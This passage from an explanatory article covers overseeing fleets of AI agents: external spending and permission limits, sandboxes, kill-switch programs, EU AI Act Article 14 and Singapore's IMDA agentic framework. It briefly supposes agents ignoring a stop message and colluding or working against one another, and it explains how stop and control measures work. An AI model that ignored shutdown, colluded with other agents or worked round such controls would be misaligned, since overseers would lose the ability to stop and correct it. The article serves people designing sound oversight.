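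Limits outside the model take less attention than alerts because a person sets them once. Like the separate logins and gateways that keep the firm's bots apart, they work regardless of what the model writes. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses them for an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the director of human resources issues a digital credential specifying which employees' records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the maximum total payment. Special hardware blocks anything outside these limits. The director makes one decision a month instead of approving every salary, although IMDA's description of the system doesn't give the number of errors it prevented.

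Limits on what agents can do can also replace some approvals. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, found that constant approval requests tired the people using its coding agents, so it let them choose a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agents can run some commands without asking. This is sensible when the worst an agent can do is break a file inside the sandbox.

Limits on single agents let through unwise acts that the rules permit, and they may also fail to protect a firm that runs many agents. Thirty bots that may each spend 1,000 dollars a day can together spend 30,000. The bank or the gateway should also enforce a limit for the whole group.

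When other methods fail, someone has to stop the agents. IMDA recommends halting an agent after a serious alert until a person has reviewed it, and preparing a fallback in case the organisation must shut the agents down. It also advises blocking actions by default when the human supervisor can't be reached. Blocking is safe for payments, but a supervisor with a full queue is also hard to reach, so the rule could stop much of the work at busy times.

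To stop the agents, the owner needs a program outside them that ends their processes, prevents them from starting new ones and cancels their logins, because the agents may ignore a message telling them to stop or never read it. The program also has to stop subagents and any payments that the bill bot has scheduled for tomorrow. This requires an up-to-date list of every agent, which IMDA wants organisations to keep because agents tend to multiply without central control.

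A full stop interrupts work halfway. The bill bot may have paid an invoice but not recorded it, and may pay it again after the restart. This disruption also gives people a reason to hesitate before stopping the bots. The firm can reduce both problems by practising a stop on an ordinary day and checking afterwards which jobs the bots left unfinished.

### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but only if the systems are high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

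The article covers all four parts of supervision. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, two people must in most cases separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

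Article 14 refers to a high-risk AI system and doesn't mention groups of agents. A swarm that one company sells as one product would presumably count as one system, with a stop button for the whole swarm. It is less clear how the article applies if an employer buys an agent that reads applications and another that ranks them from different suppliers. Each supplier may build good controls for its own agent while nobody designs any for the combination. The Act also sets no maximum number of agents per supervisor, although one could argue that a person who receives 60 minutes of requests every hour can't oversee anything effectively.

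Singapore's framework for agentic AI addresses groups of agents. The government introduced it on 22 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) added a part on systemic and multi-agent risks in version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June. That part covers agents that misunderstand one another, work against one another or collude, and behaviour that tests of single agents can't predict. IMDA advises organisations to test agents both separately and together, have them exchange structured messages instead of free text, and limit the memory they share.

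Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. It wants each agent to have an identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Unless the supervising agent in turn answers to a person, a chain of agents could end without a person responsible.

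Anthropic argues against rules that prescribe a particular method, such as requiring a person to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the number of approvals that many agents would need supports its argument. It proposes asking instead whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene, which is harder for a regulator to check than whether somebody clicked "approve".

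IMDA also gives no number of agents per person, and a general number would make little sense when one bot needs attention every minute and another once a day. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's results stop improving, and an organisation can use this method to find its own number. For agents, the results have to include the errors that people catch. If a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors with five bots running but only 11 with ten, the organisation has probably passed its limit, even if the ten bots finish more work.
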